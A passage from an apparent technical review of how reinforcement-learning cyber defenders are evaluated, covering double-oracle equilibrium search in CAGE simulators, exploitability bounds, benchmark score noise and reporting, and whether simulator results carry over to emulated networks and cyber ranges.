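Φ(s) estimates how promising a state is, and τ sets the size of the bonus. Palmer and colleagues calculated Φ by averaging the critics of earlier policies, with more weight on those the current mixture uses most. A defender then gets some credit as soon as it protects an office machine, before any penalties from an attack on the operational server. Most of the bonuses cancel over an episode because each state's Φ is added once and subtracted once, so this form of shaping does not change which policy is best.

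In preliminary runs, policies often still improved after 2.5 million steps, but training that long took about a day per round. Palmer and colleagues therefore started each new policy from one they had already trained and gave it 1.5 million more steps. Between rounds 11 and 20, neither side found a significantly better response, so the algorithm seemed to have finished. They then trained an attacker from scratch for five million steps.

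| CAGE 2 | Defender's average return |
| --- | --- |
| Defenders' mixture against attackers' mixture, after about 20 rounds | −27.30 |
| Same defenders' mixture against the attacker trained from scratch | −93.05 |
| Equilibrium after adding that attacker | −29.75 |

If −29.75 is close to the true value, about 63.3 of the 65.75 points lost were exploitability and only 2.45 came from a harder game, which is almost the reverse of the split in the worked example. The defenders could recover nearly all of the loss by changing how often they used each policy. A tester who stopped after round 20 would have reported a defender with no known weakness, even though one longer training run tripled its losses.

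Starting attackers from an existing policy probably explains the ten quiet rounds. Against a later version of the defenders' mixture, attackers that started this way took only 24 to 25 points on average, while two trained from scratch took 28.6 and 29.5. Neither beat the final estimate of the game's value, −29.63 for the defender, so the result held up better the second time.

Shaping helped the defenders. In ten runs that started from an existing policy, they averaged −29.8 with shaping and −38.3 without it. Shaping made no significant difference to the attackers.

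The final defender mixture for CAGE 2 contained only graph-based policies. The original graph-based defender scored −117.82 against an attacker trained to beat it. That attacker held privileged access to one enterprise machine for about 60% of the steps and forced the defender to keep restoring the machine. The final mixture scored −21.96 against the same attacker and mostly confined it to the user machines.

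The results were less dramatic in CAGE 4. Palmer and colleagues started with the published KEEP defender, which scored −448.24 against an attacker trained for five million steps. Two further attackers lowered its score to −484.31 and −492.33. New defenders, which blocked traffic to the important zones more often, scored −368.76 and −378.27 against the first attacker. After one round, the mixture no longer included the original KEEP. The estimated value settled at about −412, and training the attacker for longer did not change it.

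However, Rice and colleagues' hand-written attacker, Wrecker, lowered the published KEEP's score to −1115.65. If the two groups ran comparable versions of the simulator, the trained attackers were far from best responses to KEEP. The final mixture may handle Wrecker well, but nobody has published that test. Until then, −412 is best read as the value of a game against moderately good attackers.

### An upper bound on the worst case

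As with falsified observations, the worst return a tester has found is only an upper bound on the true worst return, because trained attackers are approximate best responses. KEEP's −492.33 was a correct upper bound, and its score against Wrecker is a tighter one. Finding more attackers can only lower this bound, so a buyer should assume a capable attacker could do at least this much damage.

The bound also has sampling error. If a tester trains 20 attackers and reports the defender's worst average, part of that result may be bad luck. Rerunning the chosen attacker on fresh episodes removes this bias.

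The value of the game is harder to determine, since stronger attackers lower the estimate and stronger defenders raise it. An exploitability figure is affected by both errors, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true exploitability.

Papers also define exploitability differently. Martin and Sandholm (2023) describe it as how much players can gain by changing their own strategy. Palmer and colleagues likewise measure how much the attacker gains by switching from its current mixture to a new best response. In the worked example, this gain would be 40 points, not 5. Their measure shows whether the search has finished, but it also includes points that no defender could have saved.

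Miles (2024), in *AI vs. AI*, a poster about the same BAE Systems framework, reports that exploitability on CAGE 2 fell from 39.52 to −12.50, and describes this as "132% reduction: red unable to win". Exploitability cannot be negative when best responses are exact, because the attacker could always keep its current strategy and gain zero. The final search therefore produced an attacker 12.5 points weaker than the existing mixture. This is direct evidence of a weak search, although the defender may also be strong. In PrimAITE, another simulator, exploitability fell 81%, from 0.01938 to 0.0036, which leaves a small known weakness.

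### When to stop

The usual rule is to stop when the two sides' possible gains add up to no more than a small tolerance ε. For defender mixture σ and attacker mixture ρ, the sum is

max over d of u(d, ρ) − min over a of u(σ, a)

If the best responses are exact, the value of the game must lie between these two returns, so a small gap proves that both mixtures are nearly optimal. In the worked example, just after the discovery of A3, the returns are −47.5 and −87.5, and the value of the game is −82.5.

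When the responses are trained, the gap can also be small because training failed to find a strong one. Palmer and colleagues call the result a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can improve with the training methods and computing power available to it. They prove that this is also an ordinary approximate equilibrium if those resources are enough to come within ε of a best response, but nobody can check that condition directly on a network the size of CAGE 4.

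A tester can still make an early stop less likely. The table should include every known strong attacker, such as Wrecker, from the start. If training can't produce an attacker of similar strength, its failure to find a better one is only weak evidence that none exists. After the gap closes, the tester should search again from random starting points, with longer runs and a different kind of method, such as the language-model planner in Trident. The tolerance should also be larger than the sampling noise, or the algorithm may keep adding policies that only appear to be better.

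### Computing cost and larger networks

The number of rounds has no useful general limit. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) proves that the number can grow exponentially with the size of the game in the worst case, depending on how the algorithm breaks ties. The published cyber-defence runs settled much sooner, but Palmer and colleagues' experience on CAGE 2 shows that settling can be misleading.

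Filling in the table also takes a lot of computation. If each side has 40 policies and adds two, the tester has to run 164 new pairings. At 100 CAGE 4 episodes each, this takes 8.2 million steps, nearly as many as training the four new policies for 2.5 million steps each. Deleting policies that another policy matches or beats against every known attacker would save time. On CAGE 2, most of the Cardiff policies were in this group. But a deleted policy might be the best response to an attacker that appears later, so Palmer and colleagues suggest retesting deleted policies occasionally.

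Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, reduce this cost by simulating only the pairings most likely to affect the equilibrium and predicting the rest with a learned model. Each pairing of defender i and attacker j gets the score

p_i × q_j × (uncertainty of the prediction)

where p_i and q_j estimate how often the equilibrium uses the two policies. The program usually simulates the pairing with the highest score and occasionally picks one at random, in case the model is confidently wrong.

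The enlarged worked game, with D3, shows why this can work. In equilibrium, the defender always uses D3 and the attacker always uses A3. To confirm this, a tester needs the scores of all three defenders against A3 and of D3 against all three attackers, which is five of the nine entries. Errors in the other four make no difference. In general, if the table has n_D defenders and n_A attackers, of which the equilibrium uses s_D and s_A, the number of entries that matter is

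n_D × s_A + n_A × s_D − s_D × s_A

For 40 policies on each side, with five of each in use, this is 375 out of 1,600.

Under the older guarantee, a player who deviates from an equilibrium of the estimated table can gain at most twice the table's largest error. Lanier and colleagues prove a bound that weights each error by how often the opponent uses the corresponding policy, and it was four to six times tighter on three artificial games. On two cyber-defence simulators, their method also gave the least exploitable mixtures of policies when the simulation budget was very small. These guarantees cover only the policies in the table, not an attacker that no search has found.

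Lanier and Vorobeychik (2025) built one of those simulators, *CyGym*, for game-theoretic analysis. It allows any number of devices, which can join and leave the network. Its case study models Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign that US agencies believe has been breaking into critical infrastructure since at least 2021. Equilibrium strategies tended to do better than simple fixed rules for both the attacker and the defender.

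Choosing a single action is slow in a network with thousands of devices. In *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026) add a small neural network that scores every device, and the policy acts only on those with the highest scores. The number of devices kept grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so a policy considers three devices out of 1,000 and four out of 10,000. The program also stores earlier calculations for reuse. If leaving out a device never lowers the value of the best available action by more than Δ, the resulting policy is within Δ/(1 − γ) of a best response, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, this bound is 100Δ. The proof does not account for errors in training or in the stored values.

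On a network of 1,000 devices, the new method earned an average of 0.140 points per device in equilibrium, compared with 0.070 for the same algorithm without it. On 10,000 devices, the figures were 0.010 and 0.006. These results come from only two random seeds, and they measure payoffs rather than exploitability. Each method's policies played against opponents trained by the same method, so a higher payoff may partly reflect different opponents. The experiments show that double oracle can run on a network of realistic size, but they do not establish that the resulting defender is hard to beat.

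### Other goals and missing attacks

Real attackers rarely want the exact opposite of what the defender wants. In CAGE 4, the defender loses points when users can't work, but an attacker quietly copying files gains nothing from that. The worst-case return w(d) is still valid because it covers every attacker in the game, whatever their goals, but it may be too pessimistic.

Suppose A3 in the worked example disrupts users but steals nothing. Thieves would have no reason to use it, and the original mixture of D1 and D2 still guarantees −47.5 against A1 and A2. The mixture adjusted for A3 can lose 82.5 points to A2. Preparing for A3 would therefore lower the guarantee against thieves by 35 points, but ignoring it would be a bad mistake if the attacker were a saboteur.

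In CyGym, the defender earns value from completed work, which both attacks and countermeasures can interrupt, while the attacker earns value from successful exploits. Because one side's gain need not equal the other's loss, the game may have several equilibria with different returns for the defender, and an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee its return against an attacker who behaves differently from the model. A tester should therefore report the worst-case return as well as the equilibrium for the attacker goals that seem most likely.

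Every result also depends on the simulator's actions and payoffs. *CybORG++* (2024) found that only certain kinds of exploit reliably lower the defender's score in the CAGE 2 simulator. An attacker trained to increase the defender's losses is unlikely to learn to use the others, so an equilibrium computed in a simulator with this fault may omit attacks that would matter on a real network.

The attackers described here also act only through the network. Unless the tester adds actions for falsifying reports or corrupting training data, low exploitability gives no evidence of resistance to either. CyGym partly allows for unknown attacks by giving both sides the same list of possible exploits, with probabilities, and telling only the attacker which ones it has. This covers uncertainty about which known kinds of exploit the attacker holds, but not techniques missing from the list, including any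 that attackers develop after the test.

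## What a benchmark score measures

Comparisons between RL defenders often rest on differences of a few points on the CAGE 4 benchmark. Rice and colleagues audited the benchmark to find out what those points measure. They ran two defenders, the graph-based KEEP and the hierarchical H-MARL Expert. Other researchers compare their own defenders with these two because their code and trained weights are public, not because they scored best. KEEP finished fifth of 14 in the original competition, and none of the four teams above it released code or weights.

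The audit began by reproducing the published scores. KEEP averaged −191.34, against a published −193.68, and H-MARL Expert averaged −131.34, against −129.53. For most later comparisons, the researchers ran every defender on the same 100 simulated scenarios and recorded which actions the simulator carried out at each step. (Some scores below differ slightly from these averages because they come from a single run of 100 episodes.)

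### Lost actions and charged restorations

If an agent in CAGE 4 orders a new action while its previous one is still running, the simulator discards the order without an error message. According to the documentation, agents should wait, but the observation it describes doesn't include whether an agent is busy. If the discarded order was a restoration, the team still loses a point for it.

KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid this problem because their own code checks whether each agent is busy. When Rice and colleagues turned off that check, KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −286.90 and H-MARL Expert's from −136.43 to −282.41. H-MARL Expert's agents still carried out the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes, so its extra loss of 146 points came entirely from penalties for restorations that never happened.

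This could easily distort a robustness test. Suppose an attacker sets off false alerts, and a defender without the check responds by ordering restorations while its agents are busy. The defender's score will fall even if the false alerts don't harm the network, so a tester who looks only at the score will conclude that the attack worked.

Discarded orders also affect experiments in which a person or program gives orders to a learned defender. In one experiment, a fully informed helper ordered restorations during attacks by the hand-written Wrecker. When the helper sent each order immediately, it recovered 48.7% of the points KEEP had lost to Wrecker but only 14.0% of those the hierarchical H-MARL Expert had lost. The gap was large partly because H-MARL Expert's agents were busy more often, and only 35.8% of the helper's orders took effect, compared with 60.5% for KEEP. When the helper waited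 until an agent was free, it recovered 67.3% for KEEP and 58.7% for H-MARL Expert.

The charge also matters when restorations do take place. KEEP orders about 77 restorations per episode, and the charges for them account for 41.4% of the points it loses. H-MARL Expert orders about 37, which account for 27.3% of its loss. The two defenders are 50.89 points apart, and 40.3 of those points come from the difference in restoration charges. Someone who doesn't know about the charge could mistake the whole gap for a difference in how well the defenders stop attacks.

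The one-point penalty for each restoration can also hide damage. If an attacker suppresses alerts and the defender therefore orders 40 fewer restorations, the team loses 40 fewer points. That would offset four successful attacks at ten points each, and the defender would appear unaffected.

### How much of a score is chance

The official evaluation script fixes the random seed for the simulated network but not for the defender's choices. KEEP samples its actions, so its score varies between runs. Two runs of the same two-episode evaluation gave scores of −196.5 and −181.

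To measure this effect, Rice and colleagues ran KEEP on each of the 100 scenarios with four different seeds for its choices. The standard deviation was 59.39 points between runs of the same scenario and 21.03 points between scenarios. KEEP's own sampling therefore accounts for this share of the variance in an episode's score:

59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) ≈ 88.9%

The 88.9% estimate has a 95% interval of 71.6% to 99.8%. It includes all the effects of KEEP's random choices, such as the attacker moving to a different machine after a restoration. It doesn't mean that bad luck causes 88.9% of KEEP's losses.

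The same two figures give the standard error of a 100-episode average:

√[(59.39² + 21.03²) / 100] ≈ 6.3 points

If another defender's scores vary as much as KEEP's, the difference between the two defenders' averages has a standard error of √2 × 6.3 ≈ 8.9 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 17.5 points.

The top two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard scored −113.81 and −118.46, a gap of 4.65 points. The margin of error on that gap is 17.5 points, so the first entry could be about 22 points better than the second or about 13 points worse, and the scores don't establish which is better. The gap of about 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL Expert is much larger than the margin of error.

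The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes. Bringing it down to 4.65 points would take

100 × (17.5 / 4.65)² ≈ 1,400 episodes for each defender.

Even with 1,400 episodes, a tester would miss a true gap of exactly 4.65 points about half the time, because random variation would put the measured gap below the margin. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, the tester would need about 2,900 episodes per defender.

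The calculation assumes that the two leading entries vary about as much as KEEP, which nobody can check because neither team released its defender. H-MARL Expert varied somewhat less, and using its standard deviation of about 50 points would reduce the requirement from 1,400 episodes to about 900. The published 100 episodes would be enough only if the standard deviation were below about 17 points.

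The calculation also assumes that the two evaluations are independent, that the 100 episodes are independent draws, and that their average roughly follows a normal distribution. The episodes are not independent when KEEP's version of the evaluation script runs in parallel, because with 12 processes the 100 episodes include at most 12 different scenarios. The normal approximation is also less accurate than usual because a few scenarios produce extremely variable scores.

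Scores are noisier under harsher attacks. Under Wrecker, the standard error of KEEP's average rises to 32.4 points, so a comparison between two similar defenders has a margin of error of about 90 points. A supplier could exploit this by repeating the test and publishing the best result. The best of six H-MARL Expert runs under Wrecker scored 40 points above their average, although all six used the same policy.

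### Variation between training runs

Rice and colleagues repaired faults in KEEP's training program, one of which had made every training episode start from the same network layout. They then retrained KEEP from scratch, because extra test episodes don't show how a second run of the same training would turn out.

They continued three training runs, which differed only in their random seeds, to 2,000 updates. Improvement stops there, according to a comment in KEEP's code.

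| Policy | Average score | 95% interval for policy sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained, run 1 | −316.72 | −339.08 to −294.35 |
| Retrained, run 2 | −218.71 | −234.04 to −203.38 |
| Retrained, run 3 | −189.97 | −192.39 to −187.56 |
| Released KEEP | −191.34 | −202.61 to −180.07 |

The best run matched the released defender, and the worst scored 125 points lower. Two of the three runs were still changing when training ended, so some of this spread may reflect how fast they learned rather than how good they would eventually become.

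The three averages have a standard deviation of about 66 points. Let σ_T be this variation between training runs and σ_E the variation between test episodes, which is about 63 points. If a researcher trains k policies and tests each on n episodes, the standard error of the method's average score is approximately

√[σ_T² / k + σ_E² / (kn)]

With one policy and 100 episodes, this is about 67 points. Testing that policy on 10,000 episodes lowers it only to about 66, but training five policies and testing each on 100 episodes lowers it to about 30.

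*SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of deep RL in security research, recommends at least five training runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. If two methods each varied as much between runs as KEEP does, differences below roughly 100 points would still be uncertain after five runs of each. The 51-point gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert is therefore good evidence that one released policy outscores the other, but weak evidence that hierarchical training is better than graph-based training.

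Stopping training too early can also reverse a comparison. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP with and without its check for busy agents, using four pairs of runs. The version without the check was ahead in all four pairs after 100 updates, but behind in all four after 200 and still behind at 400. Four pairs are too few to be confident that this would always happen.

Retraining against an attack can be just as unpredictable. In another experiment, the researchers continued training the released KEEP against a milder version of Wrecker. One of the three runs raised KEEP's average score over repeated evaluations by 70 points, while the other two lowered it by 52 and 124. Anyone who had made only one run could have concluded either that such training helps or that it harms, depending on the run.

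### Comparing defenders on the same seeds

Testers can remove some of the noise by giving both defenders the same random seeds. They then compare the defenders episode by episode and average the differences, so that an unusually difficult scenario affects both sides. According to Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, the variance of the average difference over n seeds is

(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀) / n

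where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the two systems' results and ρ is the correlation between them. A positive correlation reduces the noise, and a negative one increases it. In Sharma's simulations of tax policy, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Pairing made some effects on inequality clear that were uncertain when Sharma treated the same runs as independent.

Pairing can help much less in CAGE 4. If two similar defenders share only the scenario, the correlation between their scores should be about 0.11, the fraction of KEEP's variance that comes from differences between scenarios. Pairing would then reduce the 17.5-point margin only to about 16.5 points.

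Pairing episodes reduces the margin of error much more when the two runs stay similar throughout. H-MARL Expert carried out identical actions on the network with and without its check for busy agents. Pairing the episodes gave a margin of error of about 4 points on how much removing the check lowered the score, whereas treating the runs as independent would have given nearly 15.

A robustness test can pair runs of the same defender with and without a manipulation, using the same seeds for the network and the policy. The two runs are identical until the manipulation begins. After that, a single changed action can alter everything that follows, so the tester should calculate the margin from the measured differences instead of assuming pairing removed most of the noise.

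### The worst episodes and the harm behind the score

Two defenders can have the same average score and present very different risks. Suppose defender A scores −190 in each of 100 episodes, while defender B scores −170 in 95 episodes and −570 in the other five. Both average −190 overall, but over their worst five episodes A averages −190 and B averages −570.

McFadden and colleagues recommend reporting one such measure, conditional value at risk, alongside confidence intervals. It is the average of the worst results, where the evaluator chooses what fraction of all results to include. The worst 5% of 100 episodes is only five episodes, so the estimate will be rough. This is another reason to run more than 100.

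KEEP's scores have some of the same unevenness. The standard deviation of its score between runs was 36.5 points in the median scenario and 335.4 in the most variable one. A tester should examine highly variable scenarios individually, since an attacker may be able to create the conditions that make the defender unreliable.

Even the full distribution of scores doesn't reveal what happened on the network. Ten lost points might mean one successful attack or ten users who couldn't work. Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, propose measuring harm to critical services directly. Their measure is

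loss = Σ_i w_i Σ_j n_j c_ij

Here n_j is the number of steps at which the attacker disrupted service j, and c_ij is how much each disruption harms goal i, such as confidentiality or availability. The weight w_i is how much the network's owner cares about goal i.

Suppose each disruption of a database server carries a penalty of 5 for confidentiality and 3 for availability, and each disruption of a web server carries a penalty of 3 for availability alone. The table compares two invented defenders.

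| | Defender A | Defender B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disruptions of the database server | 4 | 8 |
| Disruptions of the web server | 10 | 0 |
| Confidentiality loss | 20 | 40 |
| Availability loss | 42 | 24 |
| Total with 80% of the weight on confidentiality | 24.4 | 36.8 |
| Total with 80% of the weight on availability | 37.6 | 27.2 |

A hospital worried about patient records might prefer A, while an online shop might prefer B. A supplier who doesn't know the buyer's priorities should publish the underlying figures, including how many machines the attacker controlled, for how long, and how much work users lost.

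Cadet and colleagues also calculated the loss separately for short periods within an episode. They found that periods of about a tenth of the episode usually show whether the defence recovers after the attack begins. This helps distinguish a defender that briefly loses several services from one that never regains control of a single server. Claypoole and colleagues tracked important events within CAGE 2 episodes to explain where the attacker and defender succeeded.

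Security metrics also need precise definitions. According to Rice and colleagues, 45.6% of KEEP's restorations were on machines the attacker held, but 71.6% were on machines with an alert that nobody had yet dealt with. *ACDZero* (2026) reports that 61% of KEEP's restorations were correct but does not define "correct", so readers cannot compare this figure with either of the others.

The official CAGE 4 evaluation script makes such measurements difficult because it doesn't save the true state of the network or the reward at each step. The simulator's function for breaking down the reward also fails with an error. Testers therefore need separate recording software, such as the tool Rice and colleagues released with the audit.

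### What a published score should include

Rice and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a CAGE 4 score disclose five things:

- The exact defender: a fingerprint of the trained weights, the code version, and whether the policy is the released one or a retrained copy.
- The sampling and spread: how the policy chooses actions, all random seeds, the number of episodes, and what any "±" figure measures.
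- The scenario and scoring rule, including the definition of a correct restoration if the table reports one.
- The attacker.
- The method of counting actions: whether the counts include discarded orders, how many restorations the defender ordered and completed, and whether the simulator charged for them.

A benchmark score can depend heavily on how the policy chooses actions. KEEP scores −187.32 when it samples from its action probabilities and −552.22 when it always takes the most probable action. The meaning of "±" also varies between papers. Masukawa and colleagues use it for the spread between the averages of three 500-episode runs, which was 1.42 points for KEEP. Other papers use it for the spread between single episodes, which is often dozens of times larger.

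The audit covered the CAGE 4 leaderboard and the tables in four 2026 papers. None fully disclosed the defender, the sampling and spread, the scoring rule and scenario, and the attacker. Qu and colleagues, for example, compare a team of seven defenders with teams of five. A user has also reported that the official script sums the rewards that a submission's own code returns, so a submission could in principle change its own score, though the audit gives no evidence that anyone has done this.

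The audit covers one simulator and two learned defenders, so its numbers may not apply elsewhere. In CAGE 2, for instance, actions finish in a single step, so the problem of discarded orders can't arise. Because both defenders check whether their agents are busy, the audit estimates the effect of lacking a check by disabling one, rather than by testing a defender designed without it. The retraining results come from only three or four runs of one method.

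### Pitfalls in the wider research

McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep RL to security problems, including malware detection and network defence. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 pitfalls. Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8.

| Stage | Pitfall | Papers affected, fully or partly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modelling | Defining the states, actions, rewards or transitions unclearly | 59% |
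| Modelling | Using a mathematical model that doesn't fit the security task | 35% |
| Modelling | Treating a partly hidden system as fully visible | 61% |
| Training | Leaving out training settings | 68% |
| Training | Neglecting variation between training runs | 67% |
| Training | Failing to show that learning had levelled off | 71% |
| Evaluation | Giving too little reason to use RL instead of a simpler method | 44% |
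| Evaluation | Crediting the policy with gains that may come from better information or more powerful actions | 50% |
| Evaluation | Testing in an oversimplified environment | 41% |
| Deployment | Relying on assumptions that won't hold in practice | 29% |
| Deployment | Neglecting changes over time, such as new attacker behaviour | 55% |

These percentages describe security research in general more than RL defenders. Only seven of the 66 papers concern autonomous cyber defence. The review excludes systems with several learning agents, such as the teams in CAGE 4, and most research on attacks against RL systems.

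McFadden and colleagues tested two of the deployment pitfalls on a network defender in MiniCAGE. A defender trained to move first scored −17.2 when it moved first, but −72.7 when the attacker did. Attackers and defenders don't take turns in a real intrusion, so a defender that depends on the order of play could do much worse there than on the benchmark.

They also trained defenders against the scripted attackers B-line and Meander, separately or together.

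| Trained against | Tested against B-line | Tested against Meander | Tested against a mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

McFadden and colleagues conclude that a defender trained against both B-line and Meander does better when the attacker varies. But on the mixture of attackers, it beat the defender trained only against B-line by just 1.2 points, well within the uncertainty of the two scores. The difference was much larger against individual attackers. The defender trained only against B-line lost 104.1 points to Meander, while the one trained against both lost at most 79.2 to any one attacker. A supplier who published only the score for the mixture would hide that difference.

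## Whether simulator results carry over to a real network

A CAGE 4 score measures how a defender behaves in a simulated network. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the defender may behave differently on a real network. The first, the virtualisation gap, is that the simulated network, users and attackers differ from real ones. The second, the modelling gap, arises when designers turn continuous network activity into the time steps, observations, actions and rewards that RL needs. The paper grew out of a November 2025 workshop with 25 specialists from universities, industry and government.

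Either gap can distort the result of a manipulation test. A defender may pass because the simulator leaves out ways an attacker could mislead it on a real network, or fail because the simulator leaves out something that would have protected it there.

### What a simulator leaves out

On a real network, software reads raw logs and decides which entries suggest an attack, and an intruder may be able to trick it into misclassifying activity. CAGE 4 generates alerts directly, so its tests can't reveal this kind of manipulation. Hicks and colleagues also warn against "magic" observations, which contain facts that no real sensor could supply, such as whether the attacker controls a machine. If the simulator supplies such a fact, a simulated attacker can't deceive the defender about it.

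A simulator that leaves out alert delays can also hide a weakness. Suppose, with invented times, that an attacker needs eight minutes to break into a machine, gain full privileges and disrupt a service, and that restoring the machine takes five. The defender restores it in time if the alert arrives as the break-in starts, but if the alert takes eight minutes, the restoration begins only after the disruption. A simulator that delivers every alert immediately would give this defender a perfect result, and an attacker in that simulator could never learn to exploit the delay.

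Simulators often generate false alerts at random and at a fixed rate. On a real network, false alerts may come in bursts, for example when an administrator works on several machines with the same remote-control tools that intruders use. An attacker could wait for such a burst. *Training Automated Defense Strategies Using Graph-based Cyber Attack Simulations* (2023) points out that the simulated attackers may also be unrealistic, even when the model of the network is accurate.

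Other omissions make a defender look weaker than it is. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025) added three actions to CAGE 2 that human operators have and the simulator lacked: patching, isolating and reconnecting a machine. Without isolation, a defender that is unsure about an alert may have to choose between a disruptive restoration and doing too little. Hiding one alert may also leave a simulated defender unaware of an event that a second sensor would have recorded on a real network.

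### Testing on many networks instead of one

Molina-Markham and colleagues argue that network defence is a collection of games whose rules are uncertain and may drift. They therefore propose testing defenders on a distribution of environments. A generative program, which makes random choices as it runs, produces a different network and different behaviour each time. The tester can vary:

- how many machines there are and how they connect
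- what ordinary users do, and how much
- which techniques the attacker uses, including deceptive ones
- which services must keep running, and how well
- what the defender can observe and do.

The ranges need limits, because nobody can train or judge a defender against arbitrary behaviour. But a single fixed network is a poor alternative. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) cites work by Wolk and colleagues in which just changing the order of the machines or the connections between them could make a defender much worse.

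The tester should also keep some conditions out of training. New random draws from the training generator are a weak check, because they mostly resemble what the defender trained on. A more informative test holds out a whole range, such as all networks with more than 12 machines per zone, and some combinations of conditions that appear only separately in training.

Suppose a developer trains a defender on zones of 6 to 12 machines with normal user activity. The table shows the share of episodes in which the attacker steals a protected file, using invented numbers.

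| Machines per zone | User activity | Ordinary attacker | Deceptive attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Normal | 4% | 7% |
| 16 | Normal | 5% | 9% |
| 10 | Double | 6% | 31% |
| 16 | Double | 8% | 58% |

If the owner can accept a theft rate of up to 10%, the defender passes every test against the ordinary attacker but passes against the deceptive one only when user activity is normal. The tester would next try activity levels between normal and double to find the level at which the defence fails. The average theft rate under deception, 26%, is of little use to the owner because an intruder who can choose when to strike will wait for a busy day.

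### The cost of realism

Emulation closes part of the virtualisation gap because it runs real software, but it is slow. In FARLAND, Molina-Markham and colleagues found that an emulated episode with 10 machines took an average of 10 minutes on a 16-processor system, including 82 seconds to set up the network. With 100 or more machines, an episode could take over two hours. Simulated episodes took from a fraction of a second to a few minutes, and the same games were several orders of magnitude slower in emulation.

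At 10 minutes each, the roughly 120,000 episodes of FARLAND's training experiment would take more than two years if run one after another. Testing needs fewer episodes, but covering every combination of four properties at three levels each means 81 combinations. At 100 episodes per combination, this would take 56 days on a network of 10 machines and almost two years on a network of 100. These estimates rely on 2021 figures, and parallel or faster hardware would reduce the time.

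A tester can search for attacks in simulation and then repeat the most damaging ones in emulation. This rules out false weaknesses but misses real ones that don't show up in simulation. Some emulated runs should also test conditions in which the defender did well and attacks that the simulator can't represent. Emulation can also improve the simulator. FARLAND's design uses emulated runs both to estimate probabilities for the simulator and to check finished policies.

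### From one simulator to another

Moving a policy to another simulator is easier than testing it on a real network, and it shows how much the policy depends on the simulator it was trained in. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* presents a defender that can handle networks of different sizes without retraining, but tests it in CAGE 4, so the paper doesn't show whether the defender would work in a different system.

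Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, moved attackers, rather than defenders, between simulators. They translated each simulator's observations and actions into a common description based on the stages of an attack. In one version, they also trained a neural network encoder to make observations from the two simulators statistically similar. The table gives the win rates of attackers trained in CyberWheel and moved to NetSecGame without retraining.

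| Method | CyberWheel | NetSecGame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No translation | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Common description | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Common description and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% |

The last two attackers did about equally well in NetSecGame, although one had won nearly every game in CyberWheel and the other only three in five. In a third simulator, CyberBattleSim, the attacker with the encoder won all 20 test episodes, while the one with only the common description won none. So scores in the training simulator predicted poorly which attacker would do better elsewhere. There is no obvious reason to expect defenders' scores to be more reliable.

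Saika and colleagues also compared their attackers with one that ran on an emulated network. The transferred attackers' mix of actions was closer to the emulated attacker's than the original CyberWheel attacker's was, with a distance of about 0.09 compared with 0.11, where zero means identical. This is weak evidence that they would succeed on an emulated network, because an attacker can use the right mix of actions in the wrong order. Saika and colleagues leave full emulation tests to future work.

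### From a simulator to a cyber range

The most useful evidence on defenders comes from *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026). They trained RL defenders in a simulator and then ran them on a cyber range, an emulated network for security exercises, at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The network had 37 virtual machines, while the earlier experiments they found with RL defenders on realistic networks all used fewer than ten.

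In each two-hour episode, an automated attacker called Lore tried to take over machines. Every 30 seconds, the defender's software collected new alerts from a monitoring program and translated them into possible attack steps. The defender could then power off a machine, block its traffic to other parts of the network, or wait. It lost points for every machine the attacker controlled and for every machine the defender itself made unavailable.

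Nyberg and colleagues ran 134 episodes with two RL defenders, a fixed rule that responded to every alert, and a policy that did nothing. One RL defender trained with perfect alerts and the other with a 1% rate of false and missed alerts. Five people with experience of log analysis also did the task. Lore either headed for the payroll machine (guided) or chose targets more randomly (exploratory). The table gives the average cost per episode, where lower is better.

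| Defender | Guided, no users | Guided, users | Exploratory, no users | Exploratory, users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 4,721 | 9,525 | 11,586 | 12,157 |
| RL, perfect alerts in training | 6,307 | 13,205 | 12,422 | 14,270 |
| RL, alert errors in training | 3,214 | 5,812 | 7,779 | 8,597 |
| People | not tested | 2,956 | not tested | 2,875 |

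The defender that trained with alert errors beat the fixed rule in all four conditions, so some of what it learned in the simulator carried over. The other RL defender lost to the fixed rule in all four. According to the paper's abstract, the RL agents in general beat the rule, but only one of them did.

Doing nothing scored better against the guided attacker than any automated defence did. The better RL defender beat doing nothing by 2,278 points against the exploratory attacker with users present, but that advantage could be luck. Its scores varied widely between episodes, and if the researchers split its roughly 30 episodes evenly across the four conditions, its average in this one has a standard error of about 1,700 points.

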